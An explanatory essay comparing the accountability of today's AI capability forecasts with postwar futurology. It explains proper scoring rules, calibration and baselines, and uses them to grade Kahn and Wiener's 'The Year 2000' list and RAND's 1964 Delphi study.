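# Whether today's AI forecasting is more accountable than postwar futurology

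## How a forecast is scored and what makes a forecaster accountable

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. Forecasts appear on websites that collect probabilities from volunteers, in tournaments and expert surveys, in book-length stories about the near future, and in interviews and essays by executives of AI companies. The question that draws the most attention is when machines will match people across most work, and forecasters disagree on it by decades.

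The practice has an ancestor in futurology. After the Second World War, analysts at American institutes such as RAND and Hudson described the long-term future for governments, firms and the public. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, counts *The Year 2000*, the 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, among the most famous and respected works of futurology. Futurologists published many forecasts but seldom revisited them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found no later checks on even the most prominent long-range studies, at least none by anyone connected with the original work or its funders.

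Whether today's AI forecasters do better than postwar futurologists depends partly on how they word their claims, because only some of what they publish can turn out right or wrong.

### Forecasts, scenarios and timeline claims

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a stated time, ideally with a probability. One of Muehlhauser's examples, from 1972, is that the concentration of carbon dioxide will reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It lacks a probability, but anyone with the measurements could check whether it came true.

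A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and its writers need not think the whole story is likely. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario, but its title led many readers to take it for a forecast. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Kokotajlo and his co-authors later wrote that they had never been confident of 2027, and that newspapers had compared their old *modal* year (the most likely year) with their new *median* year (the year by which the chance reaches 50%). If someone thinks AI might come soon but might also take a very long time, their modal year falls well before their median year and may itself have a fairly low probability.

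A timeline claim says when human-level or more capable AI will arrive, for instance "artificial general intelligence by 2040". Such claims are hard to score, usually because each source defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work, differently. *Broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to avoid the term by using milestones, such as the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A reader replied that these are no clearer, because people would argue for years over whether AI "could" take over, and permanent unemployability is hard to tell from ordinary unemployment.

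### Five tests

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, but the definition suits forecasters well. Openness alone does not meet it, because a document that anyone can read may never come before anybody whose job is to judge it. The consequences can be informal, and Bovens includes having to answer in front of television cameras.

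For a forecaster, the same idea comes down to five tests:

1. Clear outcome. Strangers would agree, on a set date, whether the thing happened.
2. Stated probability. The forecaster gives a number.
3. Independent resolution. Somebody other than the forecaster decides what the answer turned out to be.
4. Full scoring against a baseline. Every forecast counts, and the total stands next to the score that a simple method would have earned.
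5. Public consequence. The result is public, and a bad one costs the forecaster something.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post about the AI debate, argues that to earn prestige, a forecaster must register predictions beforehand, word them unambiguously, attach numbers, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke. It contrasts this with an imagined pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing in the markets, adds that nobody can time a recession, and takes credit whenever prices fall.

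Old forecasts are often worded too vaguely to score. Muehlhauser collected some from 1964 that predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000. It is unclear how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable, or whether a program that plays chess better than any person, and does nothing else, has a high IQ. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

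Vague probabilities protect forecasters in the same way. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. It also describes how forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Both defences are easy to use when forecasters judge their own predictions, which is the reason for the test of independent resolution.

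### Why honesty should pay: the Brier and log scores

Once a forecaster has given numbers and a neutral party has settled the answers, a formula is needed to turn the two into a score. A badly chosen formula encourages forecasters to misreport what they believe. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, saw this problem at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their verification scores by "hedging" instead of saying what they expected. He proposed what is now called the Brier score. In its usual modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

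A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score from reporting exactly what they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. That the Brier score has this property takes a few lines to prove. Let q be the forecaster's belief and p the number that he or she reports. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

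q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the squared term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than q makes the expected score worse.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. The table gives the score they should expect for reporting various probabilities under three scoring rules.

| Reported probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
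|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Under the Brier score, the honest forecast of 30% does better than a forecast of 0%, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30 (lower is better). Under absolute error, the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the 0% forecast does better, with 0.30 against 0.42. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected absolute error is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a forecaster therefore minimizes expected error by reporting 0 or 1, unless q is exactly one half.

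A scoring rule can look fair and still reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Scores FAQ*, describes a "naive" rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the right answer. When asked whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who gives the true probability, about 17%, averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Judging pundits only by whether they "got it right" is cruder still. A commentator who privately gives a technology a 30% chance, and expects the public to remember only right or wrong, has every reason to say that it will not happen.

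The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. If the forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is highest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the same change adds less than 0.02 to the penalty for a miss, and the penalty can never exceed 1. Metaculus prefers log scores because it cares most about rare events with large consequences, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters. It softens the rule by refusing probabilities below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

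### Calibration and baselines

Good forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Brier checked this in 1950 on 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had put the chance below 20%, but only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. Higher forecasts did go with more rain, but the high ones were far too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

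A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can achieve calibration by predicting coin flips at 50%. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts must also move from the average towards 1 on days when it rains and towards 0 on days when it doesn't.

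A raw Brier score means little without the base rate. In the same town, saying 30% every day gives a long-run score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50% but takes no skill. If the base rate were 10%, always saying 10% would score 0.09. A score of 0.15 may therefore be excellent on one set of questions and worse than stating the base rate on another.

The remedy is to compare the score with a baseline, a simple method that a forecaster should beat. Brier scored ten real forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, which halves the scores, these are 0.095 and 0.21. The forecasters had removed about 55% of the constant forecast's error. This slightly understates their skill, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain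 exactly three times. A constant 20%, based on past climate, would have scored 0.44 on the original scale.

How skilled a forecaster appears depends on the baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that a system can do worse than always forecasting the climate average and still beat random guesses, so skill has no absolute zero. Metaculus publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with a guess that spreads probability evenly, and a Peer score, which compares them with everyone else who answered the same question. Muehlhauser suggests comparing long-range forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight extension of the existing trend, but he complains that the old studies rarely allow either comparison.

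Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* works through a naive forecast of human-level AI (AGI) based on Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, the chance of success on the next try after N failures and no successes is 1/(N + 2). If the field began with the Dartmouth Conference of 1956 and each year counts as a try, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so the chance of AGI in 2022 was 1/67, or about 1.5%. The cumulative chance by the end of 2036 is about 19%. Epoch AI lists serious problems with the rule, including that it is too aggressive before there is any evidence. With N = 0, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year after Dartmouth. The forecast is poor, but a forecaster with a detailed theory of AI progress ought to be able to beat it.

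### Which forecasts count

A record also depends on who chose the forecasts in it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed how misleading a selection can be with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome had a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that was noise. The perfect forecaster reported the knowable part, and an ignorant one always reported the long-run average. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, although nearly all outcomes lie between −2 and 2. Over all cases the mean squared errors were 0.67 for the perfect forecaster, 0.99 for the ignorant one and 6.96 for the extremist. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the cases with the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lowest error, at 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

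The public tends to judge forecasters only on the disasters that happen. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, attention went to the economists who had predicted it, and few people asked how many other crises they had predicted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to predict disasters, since nobody evaluates the forecast if the disaster doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets the credit if it does. Specialists make the same mistake. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), two recent comparisons scored weather models only on the occasions when an extreme event had occurred, which favours models that exaggerate.

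Sorting forecasts by what happened distorts their evaluation, but sorting them by what the forecaster said, as Brier's calibration table did, does not. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the distortion faded when outcomes were highly predictable, which is more reassuring for engineers than for anyone forecasting new technology.

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report the probabilities they believe, but it does not stop them from choosing questions that favor their score. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, relays a complaint that an older points system on Metaculus, though proper, gave forecasters points on many questions even for a maximally wrong answer, so anyone chasing points would answer all of those questions. *Scoring Rules*, an article on the Alignment Forum, observes that scoring people against the crowd instead encourages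 them to answer only where they think they know more than the others.

Even an honestly calculated overall score can change with the cut-off date. *Exploring metaculus community predictions* reported a site-wide Brier score of 0.126, but a reader who tried to reproduce it got 0.092 for what he took to be the same questions. He came close to the original figure only when he used a cut-off of March 2021. Both scores may be correct, so a forecaster who is free to pick the cut-off date can choose the more favourable one.

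### What a bad score costs

In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known early test of expert forecasts, which covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics. Many of the specialists did no better than simple statistical models. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, so the results embarrassed experts as a group but no individual expert. The study easily passes four of the tests but fails the one on public consequence.

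From 2011, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament in which research teams competed openly on more than 200 questions, with the cumulative Brier score as the official measure. Tetlock's own team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Each year it moved its most accurate 2% of participants into elite groups of "superforecasters". Tetlock and colleagues argue that such contests put pressure on losers to admit mistakes or explain them away, and that the pressure grows if they keep losing. They suggest that the threat to reputation may explain why the project's forecasters showed so little overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters. This is a conjecture, and the forecasters' training and teamwork may also have contributed.

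Forecasters can also be punished for the wrong reason. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the earthquake that killed 309 people at L'Aquila three years earlier. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Lerch and colleagues cite the trial as a case of people judging forecasters by one extreme event. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance will still happen about one time in ten, and punishing the forecaster when they do teaches others to exaggerate the risk. Penalties should therefore depend on a forecaster's whole record.

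### Scoring a date

Many questions about AI are about when something will happen. A single year is a poor answer because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A full answer spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates. One way to score it is to split it into yes-or-no questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an achievement a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 60% by 2045, and it arrives in 2040. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, an average of about 0.09. A bolder forecaster who said 0%, 90% and 100% would score 0, 0.81 and 0, an average of 0.27. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores over every possible date instead of three. Lerch and colleagues describe it as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

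Metaculus uses a version of the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density a forecaster gave to the date when the event occurred. Roughly, a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over twenty years gave 5% to the right year, and one who spread it over five years gave it 20%, provided that the event fell within those years. If the event fell outside the five years, the narrower forecast scores very badly, though the site adds a small minimum density everywhere to keep the loss finite. If the event hasn't happened by the question's end date, the score depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to later dates.

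A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as a yes. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", for example, cannot resolve as a no until 2030. A forecaster could exploit this by reporting a number near 100% at the start and lowering it towards the end. Metaculus prevents this by giving every day of the question's planned life the same weight and scoring the days after an early answer as zero. The same asymmetry affects any informal tally of AI predictions made before their deadlines, because it can include early successes but not the failures that are still pending.

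Splitting a forecast distribution into shorter-term questions provides some early feedback, but not much. Suppose one forecaster's median date for human-level AI is 2060 and another's is 2100, and they put the probability of it arriving by 2030 at 5% and 2%. If it hasn't arrived by then, their Brier scores on that question are 0.0025 and 0.0004, which are far too close to separate skill from luck, and the forty years between their medians remain untested. A question that settles in 2060 can't be scored now, and a forecaster who gets it wrong may well have retired by then.

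Research on forecasting skill has the same gap. According to Muehlhauser, most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier study included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but when he published in 2005 only a few of the ten-year ones had come due. Organisers of long-range exercises have since used other people's opinions in place of the missing outcomes, for example by scoring people on how well they guess other groups' forecasts or by letting a panel of experts vote on whether the event has occurred.

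## The postwar case: Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000

All the deadlines in *The Year 2000* have passed, so anyone can now check its forecasts. Herman Kahn, the better known of its two authors, became known in the 1950s as a nuclear war strategist at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which soon employed at least 80 people, and a few years later he began to turn from war to the long-term future. Kahn and Anthony Wiener compiled the book from five years of Hudson's work, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016).

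Kahn and Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Some clearly happened, such as the pervasive use of computers in business (number 74), satellite broadcasts direct to the home (82) and cheap home video recorders (70). Others clearly did not, such as human hibernation for months or years (35), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation (27) and artificial moons to light large areas at night (99).

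### The list and the five tests

Many items fail the first test because they do not specify a clear outcome. Anyone can check whether satellites broadcast to people's homes, but "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" would have come true in almost any thirty-three-year period in history.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for any single item, but one can be inferred from what they wrote. They said that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to happen before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." This may mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred items to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance, which Muehlhauser puts at between 65% and 90%.

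He prefers the first reading because the book also has a shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, so he argues that anything on the longer list must be more likely than that. This assumes that Kahn and Wiener meant every item on the short list to be less likely than every item on the long one, and they may not have sorted the 125 items so strictly.

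Richard Albright, whose grading is described below, found that about 45 of the hundred forecasts came true. That is enough to calculate the Brier score (lower is better) that Kahn and Wiener would have earned on each reading.

| Probability given to every item | Brier score if 45 of 100 happen |
|---|---|
| 90% (they expected nearly all to happen) | 0.45 |
| 83% (the least that the second list implies) | 0.39 |
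| 65% (the weakest sense of "a great likelihood") | 0.29 |
| 50% (no knowledge at all) | 0.25 |

On every reading, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were less accurate than a coin toss. Muehlhauser calls them hugely overconfident and notes that untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

Kahn and Wiener did not arrange for anyone to judge whether their forecasts came true or to add up a score. Their list is numbered and closed, which helps a grader because nobody can quietly drop the failures. But the result could hardly have hurt Kahn or Wiener. Kahn's biographer, B. Bruce-Briggs, considers the book the most important work in futurology and writes that it gave Kahn a second public career as the leader of the field. Kahn died in 1983, seventeen years before the deadline.

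### Two counts of the same hundred items

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, gave the list to eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities, who independently marked each item on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had. The other marks were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright averaged the eight marks for each item and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

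The scale mixes two questions, whether the innovation arrived and how impressive it was to have foreseen it, so a judge has no obvious mark for a dull prediction that came true. Averaging the marks can also fail an item that had more support than one that passes. If six of the eight judges mark an item 2 and the other two mark it 3, the average is 2.25 and the item fails, although three quarters of the panel thought the innovation had arrived. If five judges mark it 1 and three mark it 3, the average is 1.75 and it passes. Muehlhauser concedes that averaging ranked categories is technically wrong, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

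The judges varied greatly in how many items they accepted. They agreed most about items with a plain meaning, like the satellite broadcasts, and least about items like the one on keeping fit. The 45% figure therefore depends partly on who sat on the panel.

The Finnish engineer and science journalist Kalevi Rantanen (2007) counts more harshly, estimating that about 20 of the hundred forecasts had come true by 2000 and that the other 80 either had not or remained unclear. His treatment of the first item, on the many uses of lasers, explains much of the gap between his count and Albright's. He puts it among the 80 because people use lasers less than Kahn and Wiener predicted, whereas Albright's judges placed it among their four best forecasts. Rantanen treats an unclear or partial success as a failure, while a judge on Albright's panel could mark the same item "Okay". He then takes off more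 for important inventions missing from the list, above all the personal computer, and concludes that about 10% of the future is predictable. That figure measures something different from the accuracy of the list, since a forecaster can be right about every item and still leave out the most important developments.

Albright also sorted the items into nine fields, according to a second abstract of his study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002): infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half at most in any other field. If Kahn and Wiener gave each computing item a 90% chance, their Brier score for those items was about 0.17, better than the 0.25 they would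 have got by giving each one 50%.

Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967 while capability rose, and that these trends continued. He advises forecasters to look for trends of that kind. The advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for Kahn and Wiener's skill, because if the trends were obvious in 1967, anyone who extended them might have done as well. Only a baseline from the time, such as a poll of engineers on the same hundred items, could settle this, and no such poll exists. The advice is also easier to follow in hindsight, since someone in 1967 could have drawn equally smooth curves for the speed of aircraft or the reach of crewed spaceflight, which soon flattened.

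### RAND's study of 1964

Three years before *The Year 2000* appeared, RAND published a more systematic forecast using the Delphi method, in which researchers poll experts anonymously several times and report the group's answers back to them between rounds. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) explains that RAND wanted to avoid the faults of meetings, where the loudest person may win and people dislike changing their minds in front of colleagues. An earlier RAND project had studied how best to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters, partly because the researchers could check them within a day. The Delphi study, by contrast, made forecasts up to fifty years ahead.

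Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe the procedure in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

The science panel first proposed inventions that the world needed and might get within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the list to 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread probability over a series of future periods for every item. Gordon and Helmer used this to work out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of having happened, then took the median across the panel. They also reported the quartiles, the two years that enclose the middle half of the experts' answers. In the last two rounds, experts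 who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and everyone could revise their estimates.

The panel's median date for the chemical correction of hereditary defects moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the range of the middle half of estimates narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. The median date for wide and socially accepted use of personality-altering drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Across the repeated questions, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. This growing agreement is not evidence that the estimates became more accurate, and Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable.

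Their summaries of the world in 1984 and 2000 are specific enough to compare with what happened. The panels' medians implied that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, people would have flown past Mars and Venus, and automatic translators would be improving world communication. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, regional weather control would be past the experimental stage, and ocean farms would be producing food on a large scale.

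The study comes closer than *The Year 2000* to stating how probable its forecasts were. Three panels gave not only a 50% year for each event but also the year by which they felt 90% sure it would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away. An event with a 50% date of 1984, twenty years ahead, would thus typically have had a 90% date of 2000. The lunar base and the flights past Mars and Venus had still not happened by then. These misses are not independent, since they all depended on governments continuing to fund space travel as they had in 1964, but a well-calibrated panel would have allowed for the possibility that funding would fall.

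Nobody seems to have scored the whole study in this way. Gordon's own review, which he calls cursory, lists thirteen forecasts he considers on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, and five big misses, including fusion power and a landing on Mars. He mentions one fuller review, but it dates from 1970, when most of the events were still in the future. His list leaves out the lunar base, the ocean farms and the universal language that automation was supposed to have produced by 2000. It also ignores dates, so automated translation counts as a hit even though it worked well only decades after 1984, the year the panel gave. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own short retrospective, is similarly lenient and counts automatic translation as having come true regardless of when it did.

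Population is the only subject on which the study can be compared with a baseline. The panel's median forecast was 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 6.1 billion in 2000, and Bauman notes that it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, some 80 years early. Gordon and Helmer remarked at the time that their experts were considerably more conservative than a straight extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, from the 1963 population of 3.1 billion would have given about 6.4 billion in 2000. That is an error of 0.3 billion, compared with 1 billion for the panel.

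RAND tested Delphi on questions whose answers could be checked. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) had eight groups of about 20 students and graduates answer 40 questions about the near future, 32 of which the researchers could settle satisfactorily. The spread of answers within a group was a guide to its accuracy, and a better one for predictions than for questions of fact. So RAND's researchers knew how to score a forecast and had a reason to do it, but they scored only short-range experiments and not the long-range forecasts that had made Delphi famous.

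Japan's government went further. In 1996 its Science and Technology Agency checked a set of forecasts from 1970–71 and found, according to Rantanen, that 26% of 588 had come true. For a second set, from 1976, the figure was 21% of 549. Both are complete official counts that include the failures. Rantanen asks whether such a figure is good or bad, which no one can judge without probabilities or a baseline.

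### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts are. He looked for large collections of forecasts that somebody had graded, considered grading some himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had done similar work. He ended up with little more than a list of obstacles, including vague wording, missing data and the lack of a baseline. Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

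Another obstacle is that, in Muehlhauser's view, many of these forecasters probably had little reason to strive for accuracy. Most of the exercises he examined had no concrete plan to check the results at a particular date, and few had several people or methods compete on the same questions. Some that did plan a check used a scoring rule that did not reward honesty. Even where one method clearly beat another, the studies were seldom designed to show which feature of the method made the difference.

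Some of the vagueness he complains of crept in later, when people summarized the forecasts. Several of his examples from 1964 match the RAND study. One is reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but those years are the quartiles of the panel's answers. A quarter of the experts named an earlier year and a quarter a later one, and each was naming only the year by which the chance reached 50%. The paraphrase turned this spread of opinion into a firm claim about when it would happen. "Sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is also vaguer than the original question. The phrase comes from Gordon and Helmer's own summary of the world in 2000, but their questionnaire had asked about a machine that could read printed English and score above 150 on standard IQ tests. The panel's median for that was 1990.

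Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and explained that precision often requires legal phrasing that respondents would find repellent. They also regretted asking for a single date for things that happen gradually. Muehlhauser mentions that forecasters can instead write down an imprecise forecast and name a person who will later rule on it, though he thinks this often costs too much. Albright's panel ruled on Kahn and Wiener's forecasts 35 years after they were made, without any instructions from the two men about what they had meant.

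Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer, has since tried to do better with forecasts about its grants. By March 2022 it had recorded 2,850 predictions, many with a percentage and a date. Its own staff score the predictions, and they had marked 743 of the 1,345 that were ready as true or false. The rest, nearly half, had no result yet, often because staff were waiting for a grant to come up for renewal. Still, this is a far fuller record than anyone at Hudson or RAND seems to have kept of their long-range forecasts.

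### Two verdicts on other futurists

People have also graded futurists other than Kahn, and their verdicts conflict. The favourable one rests on work by a small firm, Arb Research, which searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The three were chosen because they were famous for their stories, so the sample was not selected for accuracy. Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, from common knowledge at the time to a leap with no trend behind it, and Asimov's successes looked the most impressive. The conclusion was that thoughtful people making casual guesses about the distant future do tolerably well, and that today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken at least as seriously.

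The unfavourable verdict comes from a reviewer who worked from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score or too far from their deadlines. In his account, the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes, while those with good records mostly knew one field in depth. He admits that he picked this second group from memory, and people remember forecasters who turned out to be right.

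The two graders assessed different people, so both could be correct, but the gap also comes from how strictly each of them marked. The reviewer gave Kurzweil 7% on a list of 147 predictions for which an admirer had given him 86%. Arb had accepted Heinlein's forecast that a continental "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, but changed the mark to ambiguous after an objection from a reader who considered it a plain miss. None of these predictions came with a probability or a baseline for comparison, so success rates of 50% and 7% mostly reflect how generous the grader was and how bold the forecaster was.

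### The defence that futurists were not predicting

Many futurists would say that this grading misses the point. In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener deny that the book is an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Gordon and Helmer say that by "forecasting" they mean "mapping out possible futures", not predicting a single one. More generally, Amara and Salancik argue in *Forecasting* that a scientist tries to test a model of the world, while a futures researcher tries to suggest a model good enough for people to make decisions with. On this view, a scenario succeeds if it makes planners think about something they would otherwise have ignored, even if the scenario never happens.

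This is a reasonable account of scenarios, since a fire drill is useful, and not wrong, even if the building never burns down. It is much less convincing for a numbered list of innovations labeled "very likely", or for a table of years by which each event has an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer also justified their work by the large benefits of even small gains in the reliability of forecasts, and they could not have shown such a gain without checking the forecasts. Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in *The Year 2000* that are most naturally read as predictions, whatever Kahn and Wiener say in their introduction. *AI 2027* has raised the same question of whether to treat its statements as predictions.

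Another claim in this defence is that scenarios lead to better decisions. Researchers could test this by giving a scenario to some planners but not others and comparing how they coped. This would be harder than checking a list of forecasts, and it would not measure accuracy, since an inaccurate scenario could still be useful.

A related excuse is that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, so a warning that people heed looks like a mistake. Gordon and Helmer answered this objection after one of their panellists raised it. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is x. Suppose a famine has a 50% chance with no warning, and announcing a higher probability prompts more prevention, so that f(x) = 0.5 − 0.3x. Announcing 50% would lower the true chance to 35%, making the forecast wrong as soon as it appeared. Announcing about 38% would be correct,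 because f(x) = x at that point. Such a point exists whenever f is continuous, because f(x) is at least x when x is 0 and at most x when x is 1. A forecaster who understands how people will react can therefore publish an accurate probability. In practice the reaction may be as hard to predict as the event, so the argument shows only that such a forecast is possible in principle.

### A forecast that someone could settle

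In a famous quarrel of the period, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to bring shortages, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make raw materials cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted Simon's offer of a bet. They picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and a notional $200 of each. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, they would. All five metals had become cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

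The wager avoided most of the Hudson list's failings. It named the goods and the date, and public price records settled it, so the result did not depend on either man admitting he was wrong. It also had a baseline, since neither man would have owed anything if prices had only kept pace with inflation. Neither stated a probability, though accepting the bet gave some indication of how likely each thought he was to win.

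A single bet is weak evidence about who understood the world better. Metal prices swing widely from decade to decade, and Simon might well have lost with a different starting year. Losing did Ehrlich little harm beyond the money and some embarrassment, and he received a MacArthur Fellowship the same year.

### Did the field lose its credibility?

There is little historical evidence that futurologists fell from favour because they never checked how accurate their forecasts were, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise.

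Futurologists gained their standing before anyone could have known whether they were right. Gordon writes that the 1964 study and RAND's interest in systematic methods apparently "legitimized the field", which must have happened long before most of the predicted events were due to occur. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) was already praising a new attitude to planning that replaced "haphazard intuitive gambles" with sober analysis. The method won people over, together with the names of the participants, who included Asimov and Clarke in the 1964 study.

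Researchers continued to use the Delphi method afterwards. Gordon reports that they have run thousands of Delphi studies, and that a search of one database in September 2008 found 105 publications, with health sciences by far the largest field. Many of these studies don't involve predictions. In one, researchers asked 28 experts from 12 countries to agree on definitions of low back pain, and in another, researchers asked 21 experts to rank the risks of installing clinical computer systems. Agreement among experts is close to being the goal of such studies, so the lack of a track record does no harm.

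The original ambition of forecasting the distant future has fared worse, at least according to Gordon (1989), one of the field's founders. In 1963 he hoped for a new profession with standards of excellence and a growing body of knowledge, and for forecasting tools that business and government would use everywhere. Looking back, he describes most of his ideas from that time as naive. This is only one person's view, and he does not blame his disappointment on a failure to score forecasts.

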